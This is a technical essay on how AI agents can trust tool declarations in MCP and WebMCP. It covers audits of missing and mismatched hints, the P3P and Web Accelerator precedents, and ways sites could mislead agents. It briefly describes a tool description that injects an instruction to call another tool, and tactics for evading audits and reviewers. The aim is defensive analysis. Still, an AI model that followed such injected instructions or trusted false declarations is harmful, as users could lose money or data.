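Developers can add a hint to an MCP tool with a line of code, but many don't. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried once to start each of 400 servers picked at random from the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Only 195 started, and 1,626 of their 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no hints.

Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had hints on every tool and 122 had hints on none. Developers seem to decide once for a whole server, or to rely on a template's defaults, instead of considering each tool. They did much better with the list of inputs, which MCP requires. Afsar found no serious fault in any tool's list.

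The share of tools without hints may be lower among the tools people use most. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, Afsar found that 41.5% of the tools had no hints. The random sample covers only servers that run on the user's own computer, and it excludes 53 of the 400 servers drawn because they needed a password or key, as many commercial services do. But *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), which examined a different collection, found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%). Only 7% of the descriptions gave explicit guidance about security.

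An MCP client that applies the cautious defaults has to treat more than half the tools in Afsar's sample as possibly destructive, including those that only look something up. Its developers may turn off the confirmation prompts that result. WebMCP's consequential hint defaults to false, so if a site's developer doesn't set it, a bank transfer can look as minor as adding an item to a to-do list.

Developers still neglect HTML and ARIA, which they have had much longer to learn than action declarations. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, runs an automatic checker on the home pages of a million leading websites every year. The average page had 56.1 errors in 2026, up from 51 in 2025, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026). Some kinds of error, such as a text box without a label, affect an agent that reads the code, while others, such as pale text on a white background,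 do not.

Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports from the same survey that pages with ARIA averaged 59.1 errors, while pages without it averaged 42. Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026) cautions that this doesn't show that ARIA causes errors. Complicated pages probably have more of both. But the average page now has more than 133 ARIA attributes, and the extra markup hasn't made pages more accurate, which weakens the case for WebKit's plan to close the gaps in HTML and ARIA. Agiledrop also notes that the European Accessibility Act, which carries penalties for companies, took effect in June 2025, eight months before the survey. Many of the sites are outside the EU, so the survey is a weak test of the law.

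### The links that deleted pages

A wrong declaration may do no harm for years, until a program starts to rely on it. By May 2005, Google had released Web Accelerator, a program for loading web pages faster. It fetched the pages that a page linked to before the user clicked any of the links. This should have been harmless, because following an ordinary link sends a GET request, which HTTP defines as safe.

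Many web applications broke that rule by using ordinary links as "delete" buttons. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, describes reports from several users of Backpack, the company's online organiser, that their pages were disappearing. 37signals concluded that Google's program was following the delete links. Backpack's pages had a script that asked "Are you sure?", but Web Accelerator fetched the link's address without running the script.

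37signals changed Backpack to refuse these advance requests. In the comments under the post, one reader wrote that the program had deleted sales leads from his company's database, and another that he couldn't use his webmail because it kept following the "sign out" link. But a reader who tried the program on his own administration pages lost nothing, and another suspected a fault in how Google stored copies of pages. The only evidence that Google's program deleted Backpack's pages is therefore 37signals' own diagnosis, which is plausible.

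Programmers disagreed about who was at fault. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued in the comments that only people had ever clicked links behind a login, so developers had good reason to treat the rule as flexible there. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that the HTTP standard of the time used "should not" rather than "must not", and that internet standards define the two differently. But Sivonen (2005), on a W3C mailing list, called such links "objectively wrong" and thought Google could follow them without being responsible for the result.

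Sivonen's reading fits the standard better, since the standard frees the client from blame for side effects it didn't request, but users still lost pages. Google appears to have accepted in practice that following the standard wasn't enough. *Google Web Accelerator* (Deaton, 2005) quotes a help page from October 2005, according to which the program skipped encrypted pages and any link with a question mark in its address, as many delete links had. Google had stopped relying on GET in the places where developers most often misused it.

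The delete links were an honest mistake. Developers used links because HTML made it awkward to send anything but a GET without a form, and this did no harm as long as a person read the confirmation question before clicking "OK". A WebMCP tool could cause the same accident. If a developer attaches "Are you sure?" to the delete button, but the tool's function sends the deletion straight to the server, an agent that calls the tool will never see the question.

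### Comparing descriptions with code

Researchers can find errors in MCP tools because many developers publish their code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. Their software gathered each tool's code and the functions it called, up to three calls deep, and a language model then compared the code with the tool's description.

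A model's answer can depend on how a question is worded, so the software asked the model whether the two matched and then whether they conflicted. If the answers contradicted each other, it asked the model to weigh the reasons given for each. On 400 tools that the researchers also checked by hand, the software found 47% of the mismatches with the first question alone and 97% with the whole procedure.

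Of the 17,030 tools with a description, 1,907 (11.2%) didn't match their code. At least one such tool was present on 35% of the servers. Some examples:

| Description | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user explicitly approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Converts a PDF file on the user's computer | Uploads the file to another company's service |
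| Repeats a message | Repeats the message and adds a secret key from the server |
| Gives local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |

An agent that trusted the first description would assume the tool's developer had handled asking the user, so it would have no reason to ask, and the user would find out about the order only when it went through.

The true rate is probably a little higher than 11.2%. In the sample checked by hand, 8 of the 200 tools that the software had marked as mismatched were fine, and 5 of the 200 it had passed were mismatched. At those rates, about 2,200 of all 17,030 tools, or 13%, would be mismatched. Shi and colleagues also compared their software with MCPDiff, an earlier program whose method they had rebuilt. MCPDiff caught 90 of the 197 confirmed mismatches and their software caught 192, but theirs was almost certain to do better because they had drawn the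 sample from its results.

In the largest group of mismatches, 35.4%, the tool's description went beyond what its code could do, probably because developers described what they planned to build. In another 24.8%, the main fault was that the description left out an effect, such as changing a file or sending a copy of the data elsewhere. This affected about 470 tools, just under 3% of those with a description. That rate is tolerable for tools that report the weather but too high for tools that make payments.

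The study can't show how many of these developers meant to mislead. Some surely didn't know they were writing for agents, because the standard Python toolkit for MCP can take a tool's description from the note that programmers write for each other at the top of a function. Another 2,170 tools had no description, probably in part because their developers hadn't written such a note. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), an audit of 10,831 MCP servers, calls this habit "Code-First, Description-Last". It found wrong explanations of the inputs on 3,449 servers, almost a third. An agent relying on one of these could enter a total where the tool needed a price per item.

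These results don't apply directly to websites. Many MCP servers in public lists are hobby projects, and a shop that loses orders when a tool breaks has more reason to test it. But a shop's server code is private, so researchers couldn't check its tools in the same way.

### Declarations that somebody else wrote

The person responsible for a site often hasn't written its declarations. Most of the Shopify stores surveyed, for example, used the platform's template for their agent files. The template can't include a restocking fee that one merchant added last week, and the merchant may not know the file exists.

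Shared templates can also spread errors. In Shi and colleagues' audit, 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatched tools, and the same kind of mismatch tended to recur within a server. The researchers suggest that this is because developers repeat habits and reuse templates. If an agent's maker found an accurate description at one shop, trusting every shop on the platform would be reasonable for tools that run the platform's own code, such as Shopify's cart tools, but risky for anything a merchant can change.

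Scripts from other companies are another source of these problems, since they can register tools in the site's name. Suppose a company that collects product reviews for a shop registers `submit_review`, and the function also adds the customer to the company's own mailing list. To an agent, the tool would appear to belong to the shop, though the shop's owner may not know it exists. The reviews company has no reason to mention the mailing list.

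### How websites got past Internet Explorer

The best evidence of deceit comes from an earlier attempt to have websites describe themselves to software. In 2002, W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a format in which a site could state what it did with visitors' data. A site could publish a full policy and also send a short one, called a *compact policy*, with its cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser stores so that a site can recognise it later. A compact policy was a row of codes. For example, `TEL` meant that the site used data for telephone marketing, and `NID` meant that it kept nothing that could identify the visitor.

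Microsoft's browser, Internet Explorer, acted on these codes. By default, versions 6 to 8 rejected third-party cookies that came without a compact policy, or with a policy stating that personal data was collected without giving the visitor a choice. Rejection stopped an advertiser from tracking people, and could break features on ordinary sites, such as logins inside a frame.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and used a program to look for codes that didn't exist, required codes that were missing, and codes that contradicted each other. They found at least one of these faults in 11,176 policies, about 34%. Internet Explorer would have accepted 98% of the faulty policies.

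The browser searched only for certain unacceptable combinations of codes. It ignored codes it didn't recognise, and it didn't check that the compulsory ones were there. Under P3P's rules, leaving out a practice also meant that the site didn't engage in it. The less a site declared, the better it looked. Internet Explorer accepted every policy in this table:

| Who sent it | Compact policy | What was wrong with it |
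|---|---|---|
| Amazon | `AMZN` | No such code exists |
| Facebook | `DSP LAW` | It covers only how to resolve disputes and leaves out all use of data |
| Hulu | Several codes, including `NID` | Hulu's privacy policy for human readers mentions linking cookies to people's identities |
| 2,756 of the websites | `CAO PSA OUR` | It leaves out what data the site collects and how long it keeps them |

Typing mistakes explain some of the faults, such as the many policies with `OPT` in place of `OTP`. They don't explain `AMZN`, or `HONK`, which was Facebook's entire policy in 2009. Leon and colleagues found that 26.9% of sites with a faultless compact policy had published the full policy that P3P required, against 9.9% of sites with a faulty one. They concluded that most of the faults came from people who wanted their cookies accepted and didn't consider whether the policy was accurate.

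The last policy in the table came from Microsoft's support site, which recommended it to developers whose pages had stopped working because Internet Explorer treated a site's own pages as a third party's when they appeared in a frame. A writer on the O'Reilly blog recommended a longer policy that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". This longer policy contained no fault that a program could detect, and 4,360 websites were using it. When Leon and colleagues examined 30 of those sites by hand, they found no privacy policy for human readers on 15, and none of the policies on the others properly matched the codes.

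This copying falls somewhere between error and deceit. A developer who pastes in a line of codes to repair a login may not know that it includes promises about telephone marketing. The advice that developers found online probably mattered too. On one popular question-and-answer site, someone posted an example policy with a warning that the codes had real meanings and that sending false ones meant lying to users. That policy didn't appear anywhere in the data. Leon and colleagues credit the warning, although few people may have read the answer.

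In February 2012, Microsoft publicly accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings, as Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012) reports. Google, Facebook and others were sending the words "This is not a P3P policy" in place of codes, according to a press report that Barnes (2012) forwarded to a W3C mailing list. The statement was true and a person would have understood it, but Internet Explorer found no unacceptable codes in it and stored the cookies. The press report also states, citing Cranor, that about a third of websites did this. The figure looks like the 34% from her study. That percentage includes typing mistakes and covers only sites that sent a policy.

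In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Rachel Whetstone, a senior vice president at Google, replied that nobody could follow Microsoft's rules and still offer features such as Facebook's "Like" button or signing in to other sites with a Google account. She added that Microsoft's own live.com and msn.com were among the sites with faulty policies. Her point about the "Like" button is a fair criticism of P3P, which was older than these features. It also explains why sites misused the format, since a company risked losing such a cookie if it described the cookie truthfully but kept it if it sent nonsense. Microsoft removed support for P3P from its browsers in Windows 10.

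App stores have since revived the idea in a form that people can read. Apple has required developers since December 2020 to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their answers in the App Store as a privacy label without verifying them first. In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford reported that most of the iPhone apps they examined that were labelled as collecting no data contained tracking code from other companies. Many of these labels are probably errors, because developers often include such code without studying what it does. Millions of people could read the labels, but that didn't keep them accurate, because customers can't see where an app sends data.

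### When a false declaration pays

With P3P, a website benefited immediately from a false policy, because the browser stored the site's cookie. The browser never checked the policy, and the visitor never saw it. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that P3P policies were legally binding, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) hadn't acted against any false ones by the time of the 2010 study.

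Sites could get a similar reward from agents. A client may skip its question to the user if a tool has the read-only hint, and Model Context Protocol acknowledges that a server can set this hint and delete the user's files anyway. An ordinary shop would face a milder temptation. Suppose agents bring it 1,000 orders a month at an average of £74, and 5% of customers change their minds when the agent asks them to confirm. The question costs the shop £3,700 a month in sales. The owner can avoid this without lying by leaving out WebMCP's consequential hint, because a missing hint is treated as the most favourable answer, as with P3P. If anyone complains, the developer can call the omission an oversight.

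Subscriptions give a site a stronger motive to mislead, since the customer may pay for months before noticing. A description such as "Start a free 30-day trial" can be true but leave out the £12 monthly charge that follows. A shop could also promote extras by giving its cart tool an input named `protection_plan`, with "recommended" in its description. An agent trying to be thorough might then accept the plan on the user's behalf.

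In a 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in its Prime membership without their consent and had deliberately made it hard to cancel. In some cases, it said, the button that completed a purchase didn't make clear that the customer was also joining Prime. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The case concerned screens made for people, but a tool named `place_order` with the same omission would mislead an agent in the same way, and customers would have no button to photograph as evidence.

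Sites can also use tools to collect data. Huang compares two versions of a tool for finding dresses. One asks for a size and a price, while the other also asks for the shopper's age, location and whether she is pregnant. A person who saw these questions on a search page would probably leave them blank or go to another shop. An agent may already have the answers from the user's history or stored preferences, and could supply them without telling the user. The shop could then build a profile of someone who hasn't logged in.

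The tool does accept those inputs, so this declaration contains no false statement, but it misleads the agent by implying that a search for dresses needs them. An audit that compares descriptions with code, like that of Shi and colleagues, could miss this, since the code might use every input. Somebody would have to judge whether asking for those inputs was reasonable.

Some companies would prefer that agents didn't visit their sites. A shop that earns money from advertisements beside its search results loses that income when an agent skips them. It could block agents openly, as Amazon has. It could also offer them tools that work badly, or mark every tool as consequential so that constant requests for confirmation drive customers back to the page. An outsider would find it hard to distinguish these tactics from the ordinary neglect in Afsar's sample.

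### Statements that only machines read

Customers, staff, competitors and journalists can all see a false statement on a web page and keep a screenshot of it, but few of them will ever read a tool's description. A company can therefore give people and software different accounts. Hulu's privacy policy, for example, mentioned linking cookies to people, while its machine-readable compact policy denied keeping anything that identified them.

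A shop also risks losing fewer customers with a misleading description than with a misleading page. If it hides its cancellation fee on the page, some customers will notice and buy elsewhere. If it hides the fee only in the description, people who use the page still see it, so the shop risks only the customers who come through agents, who may be a small part of its business.

A site can also give different visitors different declarations. Kang and colleagues showed that servers can recognise agents by their behaviour, and a page can change its tools at any time. A dishonest shop could register accurate tools when a visitor looks like a researcher's program and misleading ones when it looks like a customer's agent. It could vary its visible pages in the same way, but a customer watching the agent might notice the difference.

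A site can have honest reasons to give agents separate content. A text file without pictures or menus saves an agent time, and a tool description has to contain details that most people wouldn't want to read. The content becomes deceptive when the price, terms or effects differ from those that people get. Honest and deceptive uses both need a separate channel, and an agent that sees only its own version can't easily tell them apart.

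A developer can also write a description to influence the model instead of informing it, using text that the site would be unlikely to show to people. The description might praise the tool above its rivals or include an instruction unrelated to the user's request. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) examined the servers in one public registry and identified six tools with suspicious descriptions. One contained an instruction for the model to call another tool after finishing its task. The small number suggests that crude manipulation was rare in that registry at the time, though the check would have missed anything subtler.

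Programs can read descriptions written for machines in bulk, which helps in catching false ones. Leon and colleagues checked 33,139 compact policies automatically. They could compare only 41 sites' compact policies by hand with the privacy policies written for people. They found major discrepancies on 15 of those sites, though they hadn't chosen the 41 at random, so the proportion means little for the web as a whole. Few of the shops that might deceive an agent will ever be checked by hand, but a program could at least collect every shop's declared price and compare it with the one on the page.

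### Why most sites would rather be accurate

The P3P figures are too pessimistic a guide to shops' declarations. A visitor who lost some privacy because of `AMZN` had no way to notice. If an agent books a table with a declared deposit of £20 and the restaurant takes £30, the customer will notice on the bank statement and probably phone the restaurant. The owner then has to refund the money and apologise, and may still get a bad review. If the customer asks the bank to reverse the payment, the owner may also pay a fee. For most businesses, an extra £10 isn't worth the trouble.

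Most shops also want agents to succeed. If an agent misunderstands `update_cart` and empties the basket, the shop loses a sale, so its developers have a reason to describe the tool properly. A restaurant values its regular customers more than any single booking. The agent's maker also has many more customers than the restaurant, and might send them elsewhere after a few complaints. The audits fit this view, because most of the faulty MCP tools that Shi and colleagues found seem to result from haste or ambition.

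The law also discourages false declarations. A false price is illegal in many countries, and a court probably wouldn't excuse one because the shop had given it to the customer's agent. The regulators who discussed P3P in 2002 took the same view of machine-readable statements, but they didn't enforce it. Private supervision was no better. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, had given its seal to 391 sites with compact policies, and 134 of these policies (34%) were faulty, the same rate as for websites in general.

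These pressures work best on facts that customers learn soon. Customers notice a wrong price, a wrong date or a missing parcel within days, and they know whom to blame. But a subscription renews a month later, a refund rule matters only to customers who cancel, and customers may never learn that a shop sold their email address. A dishonest shop can therefore build a good reputation by always giving the right price, while its description of `place_order` omits the renewal.

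## What an agent can do with a declaration it cannot verify

An agent that reads the description of `place_order` can't tell whether the shop left out a renewal, but it still has to decide whether to call the tool and whether to ask the user first. MCP's designers argued about this problem before they added hints to the protocol.

### What use is a hint that a client can't trust?

In a review of the proposal quoted on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wrote that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but he wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". If a client skips confirmation for every tool marked read-only, any server can avoid confirmation by marking its tools read-only.

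Basil Hosmer, who wrote the proposal according to Dumbris's *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), went further and argued that clients should ignore every hint from a server they don't trust, even the title, which is only the tool's display name. In his view, hints help only when the client already has another reason to trust the server.

The final specification is milder. It calls all of these labels hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust and how much weight to give their hints.

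The maintainers have since turned their distinction between *hints* and enforced *contracts* into a test for new labels. If a label is useful only when it is true, they think its proposer wants a contract, which should be enforced by the login system, the network connection or the software that runs the tool. For example, a shop could give an agent a login that can't place orders, so the agent couldn't buy anything however the shop had labelled its tools.

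By this test, the title is a good hint, because a false one can at worst put a misleading name on the screen. A read-only hint from an unknown site is a poor one, because its main use is to let the client skip asking the user for confirmation, which makes sense only if the client believes the hint.

The specification doesn't define a trusted server, and trust is usually a matter of degree. A client needs some way to decide how much trust is enough.

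### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Suppose an agent is about to call a tool that the site has marked read-only. If it asks the user first, it takes up a little of the user's time. If it doesn't ask and the mark is false, the user may lose money. Let *C* be the cost of asking, *H* the harm from a bad call, and *p* the share of calls to "read-only" tools that do this harm. The agent should skip the question only if

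*p* × *H* < *C*, which is the same as *p* < *C* / *H*.

Ten seconds of a person's time at $18 an hour cost $0.05. If a bad call costs $50, the agent can tolerate a share of 0.05 / 50, or 0.1%. The result depends heavily on the harm, as these illustrative figures show:

| Share of calls that do harm | Harm per bad call | Expected loss per call without asking | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
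| 1 in 2,000 | $50 | $0.025 | $0.05 | Skip the question |
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $0.05 | $0.05 | Either |
| 1 in 200 | $50 | $0.25 | $0.05 | Ask |
| 1 in 200 | $5 | $0.025 | $0.05 | Skip the question |

An agent can therefore accept the same hint from the same site in one situation but not in another. If the user isn't logged in and the shop has no card on file, a false "read-only" hint can do little damage. If the shop has a stored card, the agent should base *H* on what the tool could do with that card, since the tool's description may be false.

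The agent doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it. In the audit of MCP servers by Shi and colleagues, the main fault in just under 3% of the tools with a description was that the description left out an effect. If one in ten of these omissions cost the user $50, about 0.3% of the tools would be harmful, three times the share the agent can tolerate. This is only a rough estimate, because the audit checked descriptions, not read-only hints. But it shows that an agent can't assume the share is small enough just because most developers are honest.

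The share of read-only hints that are false also depends on what agents do. As with P3P's codes, a false hint benefits a site only once software acts on it, so a share measured before then will be too low. An agent maker that wants to rely on hints should therefore estimate the share for a particular group of sites, such as those a platform has checked, and keep measuring it.

### Warnings and reassurances

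The rule applies only to hints that make the agent less careful. The agent needs much less trust to act on a hint that makes it more careful.

| Hint | What happens if the agent believes it and it's false | Whether to act on it on an unknown site |
|---|---|---|
| `consequentialHint: true` | The agent asks an unnecessary question | Yes |
| `untrustedContentHint: true` | The agent treats harmless text with suspicion | Yes |
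| `readOnlyHint: true` | The agent may buy or delete something without asking | No |
| `destructiveHint: false` (MCP) | The agent may skip a warning before a deletion | No |
| `idempotentHint: true` (MCP) | The agent may retry after a failure and order twice | No |

With the figures above, the agent loses $0.05 if it believes a false warning and may lose $50 if it believes a false reassurance. A shop has little reason to warn customers about a harmless tool, because each confirmation question gives them a chance to change their minds. So a simple policy is to let an unfamiliar site's hints add questions but never remove them. The agent also shouldn't treat a missing consequential hint as evidence that the tool is harmless.

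A client can use a flag it doesn't trust, provided that the flag can only make it more cautious. This policy partly answers Spahr-Summers, but it makes the read-only hint, which MCP clients use most, useless on unknown sites.

Unnecessary questions take ten seconds each, and they also lead users to stop reading the questions. Suppose 1 call in 200 would cost the user $50. If the user always notices the bad call, asking before every call prevents an average loss of $0.25 per call, five times the question's cost of $0.05. If the user has become careless and notices only one bad call in ten, asking prevents an average loss of only $0.025, half the question's cost. A site that marks everything as consequential can make users careless, and they may then approve a bad purchase on a different site.

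A site can also use warnings to steer the customer. Suppose a travel site offers the tools `book_with_insurance` and `book_without_insurance`, and marks only the second as consequential, although both charge the card. An agent that follows the hints will ask the user about the cheaper booking and complete the more expensive one without asking. The user may also conclude that travelling without insurance is the risky choice.

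An agent can reduce both problems without ignoring warnings. It can apply its own rule to every payment, so that it asks the same question for both bookings. It can write the question itself, with the price and the refund terms, instead of repeating the site's text. If a site marks its search tool as consequential, the agent can stop treating that site's hints as warnings and rely on its own judgement. But a site could try to get its warnings ignored so that a real charge goes through unnoticed. The agent should therefore still ask before any payment, deletion or message, regardless of how often the site has warned before.

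### What agents do with hints today

*MCP Tool Annotations: Every Hint and Its Default Value* (updated October 2026), by MCP server developer Marc Nuri, compares how several clients use the hints. The table below combines some of his findings with the published policies of agents that use tools on web pages.

| Client or guidance | Where the tools come from | What a read-only hint can do |
|---|---|---|
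| VS Code | MCP servers | The tool runs without a question |
| Codex CLI | MCP servers | By default, the tool runs without a question |
| Goose, in "Smart Approve" mode | MCP servers | The tool runs without a question, and if the hint is missing, the model judges |
| Claude | MCP servers | The tool can run without a question |
| ChatGPT | MCP servers | The tool counts as read-only, and a tool without the hint needs confirmation |
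| Chrome's guidance to agent developers | Any web page | The agent can stop assuming that the tool changes something |
| ChatGPT's site tools | Any web page the user lets it use | It can't authorise a sensitive action |
| agent-browser | Any web page | It can't bypass the agent's confirmation rules |

MCP clients rely on the hint far more than Hosmer wanted. They can justify this because a user usually has to install or enable an MCP server, which Nuri describes as the real decision about trust. According to Model Context Protocol's account, too, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. Once installed, a company's own server that only its staff can reach therefore gets the same treatment as a stranger's server from the internet. The maintainers would like clients to trust the company's server more, but few do so yet.

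Users don't install websites, so an agent can't use installation to decide which sites to trust. According to TinyFish's *The honest version we built for machines*, the security considerations in the WebMCP proposal name "misrepresentation" by tools as a threat, along with prompt injection.

Under the June advice from Chrome for Developers (2026), an agent assumes that a tool changes something unless the description or the read-only hint clearly states otherwise. This is safe for tools whose developers wrote nothing. But the exception applies no matter who wrote the statement, so a dishonest shop can meet it by setting the hint or adding "This does not place an order" to the description. The rule is looser than MCP's, although a web page is usually less trusted than a server the user chose to install.

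The same guidance recommends other checks, but they mostly guard against prompt injection. An agent should visit only sites relevant to the task, which keeps it away from unrelated sites but not from a dishonest shop where the user wants to buy something. Classifiers should scan tool descriptions for hidden instructions, but they won't catch a false price, because it looks just like a true one. A second model should compare each planned call's tool name and inputs with the user's request. It would probably stop an agent from calling `place_order` during a search, but it would let through a tool named `check_availability` that secretly makes a booking.

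OpenAI has taken a stricter approach with WebMCP, which it added to the ChatGPT desktop app's built-in browser in August 2026, as Search Engine Journal reported. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it makes purchases, deletes data, sends messages, changes account permissions or shares personal information. Neither a website nor its tools can authorise these actions on the user's behalf. The policy depends on the kind of action, so a read-only hint on a checkout tool does not remove the need for confirmation if ChatGPT recognises the tool as a checkout.

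Before each call, ChatGPT reviews the tool and the information the tool would receive. This works well for catching a dress search that asks whether the customer is pregnant, but less well for catching a tool named `save_cart` that charges a stored card. The call would contain no card number and the charge would happen on the shop's server, so ChatGPT would be judging the tool mainly by the shop's description. OpenAI doesn't claim on its page to solve this problem, and it advises people to use only websites they trust.

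agent-browser, a tool that lets agents operate a browser, states the limit openly. Hints from a page can't bypass the agent's confirmation rules, and restricting an agent to certain sites doesn't "prevent a page from lying about a tool's effects".

These policies protect users from a false hint only when the agent can identify the action in some other way. Further protection requires making false declarations rarer, which lowers *p*, or limiting what a false one can do, which lowers *H*.

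### Review before listing

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a directory of MCP servers that users can connect to ChatGPT or Claude, and both check a server before listing it. Gmail similarly vets the senders of its one-click buttons.

OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity and prove that they control the server's web address. They also supply a test account, a video, five requests that the server should handle and three that it should refuse. OpenAI's reviewers can then compare the tools' behaviour with their descriptions. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer quotes a rejection stating that a tool's hints didn't appear to match its behaviour. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* no longer require a written reason for each hint, which saves developers work but gives reviewers one less statement to check.

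The guidelines also improve on the official definition, which lets a purchase count as non-destructive. OpenAI requires developers to mark a tool as destructive if its effects are irreversible, and it mentions transactions and sent messages. It also warns that a tool doesn't become non-destructive merely because the user can undo the action. A reviewer can therefore insist on a meaning that the protocol leaves open, but the same hint may then mean different things on servers inside and outside OpenAI's directory.

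Anthropic refuses tools whose effect depends on the input, so a developer has to split any tool that can both read and change data through a web service. Anthropic scans each new server automatically and, by default, lists it as "Community". Some listings that Claude users find especially useful get a slower review, in which people test every tool, and are then labeled "Verified". Tools run the same way under both labels, so a read-only hint that only a program has checked can let a tool run without confirmation.

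In an April 2026 copy of Anthropic's developer Q&A, missing hints were the most common cause of rejection, at 30%. These are easy to detect, and the figure suggests that review can at least get developers to add hints they would otherwise leave out. Anthropic can also remove a server from its directory after listing it, at any time and for any reason, including user complaints.

Reviewers are much less likely to catch deliberate deceit, because the developer supplies the test account and can make the action behave properly for that account alone. Even with an honest developer, a test account may have no real card, no expired discount and no colleagues who would receive a message, so some side effects won't occur during the test.

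Servers also change after the review. OpenAI scans listed servers every day and holds back any tool update that its automatic checks flag, but the scan can't detect a change to the code behind an unchanged description. Holding back an update can also cause a mismatch between a tool's description and what the tool does. If a restaurant raises its deposit to £30 and updates its description on the same day, ChatGPT may keep showing £20 until OpenAI approves the new text. OpenAI asks developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved inputs in the meantime, but this doesn't cover a change in price.

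Both companies avoid part of the problem by excluding risky services. Anthropic doesn't list software that transfers money or carries out financial transactions for users, unless the company has agreed in writing. OpenAI allows shops to sell only physical goods and normally requires customers to pay on the shop's own site. It bans plugins from starting subscriptions, so the hidden renewal can't arise there if developers follow the rules. These exclusions limit *H* more reliably than testing each tool would, but they mean the directories offer little evidence of how well review works for payments.

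Agents reach ordinary websites without going through a directory that could vet them, though independent audits could fill some of that gap. Ora, for example, checks sites' WebMCP tools. Its *webmcp.com WebMCP audit* found that all six tools on webmcp.com lacked a read-only hint, and scored the site 0 out of 4 for this. The next check, which looks for hints that contradict what a tool does, didn't apply because the site had made no claim to check. An audit that penalises false hints but not missing ones would encourage sites to declare nothing.

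### Limits that a server or browser enforces

A limit that doesn't depend on the declaration works even if the declaration is false. Nuri's own MCP server shows how easily limits and declarations get mixed up. It operates Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many computers. In his test, with three groups of tools switched on, the server offered 23 tools, which fell to 17 with a setting that hides destructive tools and to 15 in read-only mode.

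In read-only mode, the server offers only the tools that carry the read-only hint, so an agent can't call the others through it. The server enforces the hint this way, but it still relies on its developers to label each tool correctly. Even with correct labels, one of the read-only tools returns the login details for the Kubernetes system, and an agent that can run other commands on the computer could use them to make changes. Nuri therefore advises users to give the server a login with only the permissions they want the agent to have, which limits the agent however the tools are labelled.

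Even a good limit helps only people who use it. Model Context Protocol reports that about 17% of users have turned on the read-only mode in GitHub's MCP server.

A shop could offer a similar choice in the customer's account, such as a login for agents that can search and fill a cart but not pay. This would prevent accidental payments, whether the agent misunderstood a tool or the tool's code had a careless mistake. It wouldn't stop a shop that intends to cheat, because the shop itself would enforce the limit. Against such a shop, the limit has to come from somebody else, such as a bank that provides a card number with a £100 spending cap. The cap would also limit losses at a fake store.

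A browser could also enforce some read-only hints by blocking every request except GET while an agent's call to a read-only tool is running. Yuan and colleagues did something similar to protect Gitea when their program clicked all over its pages. This would stop a "read-only" tool that places an order with an ordinary POST, whether the developer lied or made a mistake. But a shop could still place the order in response to a GET, which is how the old delete links worked. A tool could also store the order in the page and have another script send it after the call ended. To prevent that, the browser would have to restrict the whole page, which the user may be using at the same time. Honest developers who use POST for long searches would also have to change their code.

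### Comparing what a tool declared with what it did

Jones (2025) responded to WebMCP's statement that a tool's declared intent may not match its behaviour. In a comment to W3C's security group, he called for "a separate evaluation layer to test the intent against the results". An agent could do a simple version of this by checking the cart, the order history and the user's email for anything new after calling a tool marked read-only.

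This check would catch a tool that empties the cart or places an order, as long as the shop records the order where the customer can see it. It would miss the shop selling the customer's email address overnight, or a subscription that starts charging in a month. It also comes too late for the user whose agent discovers the problem, unless the action can still be undone.

It can protect later customers, though, if the agent's maker collects the results. The maker can then estimate how many harmless calls are needed before an agent can skip the confirmation. If 0.1% of calls are harmful, the most that the agent can tolerate when the harm is $50, the chance that 3,000 independent calls are all harmless is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 calls without a problem, the maker can be fairly confident that the share of harmful calls is below 0.1%, provided the check would have noticed the harm.

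A large shop might reach 3,000 calls in a morning, but a restaurant whose tools receive 20 calls a day would need five months. Any change to the restaurant's tools in that time could make the earlier calls irrelevant. The method also assumes the site behaves consistently. A dishonest site could treat its first 3,000 visitors well, or cheat only customers with a stored card. The method is therefore better at finding mistakes, which tend to affect everyone, than at finding fraud.

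For this to work, the agent's maker has to keep records of what its users do on other companies' sites. Some users will object, particularly if the agent has to read their email to look for an unexpected order.

Software that applies a company's rules, such as a rule that no destructive tool runs without approval, can also supplement the hints with observed behaviour. Model Context Protocol's maintainers point out that such software doesn't need perfectly trustworthy hints if it compares them with other information.

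### Receipts

When a customer and a shop disagree about what a tool was supposed to do, the customer needs a copy of the tool's description. With WebMCP, the agent usually has to keep that copy. ChatGPT lists the site tools it used, in order, in the conversation, and the browser has a list of recently used tools. OpenAI doesn't mention whether ChatGPT also saves the description as it stood at the time of the call, which would matter most in a dispute.

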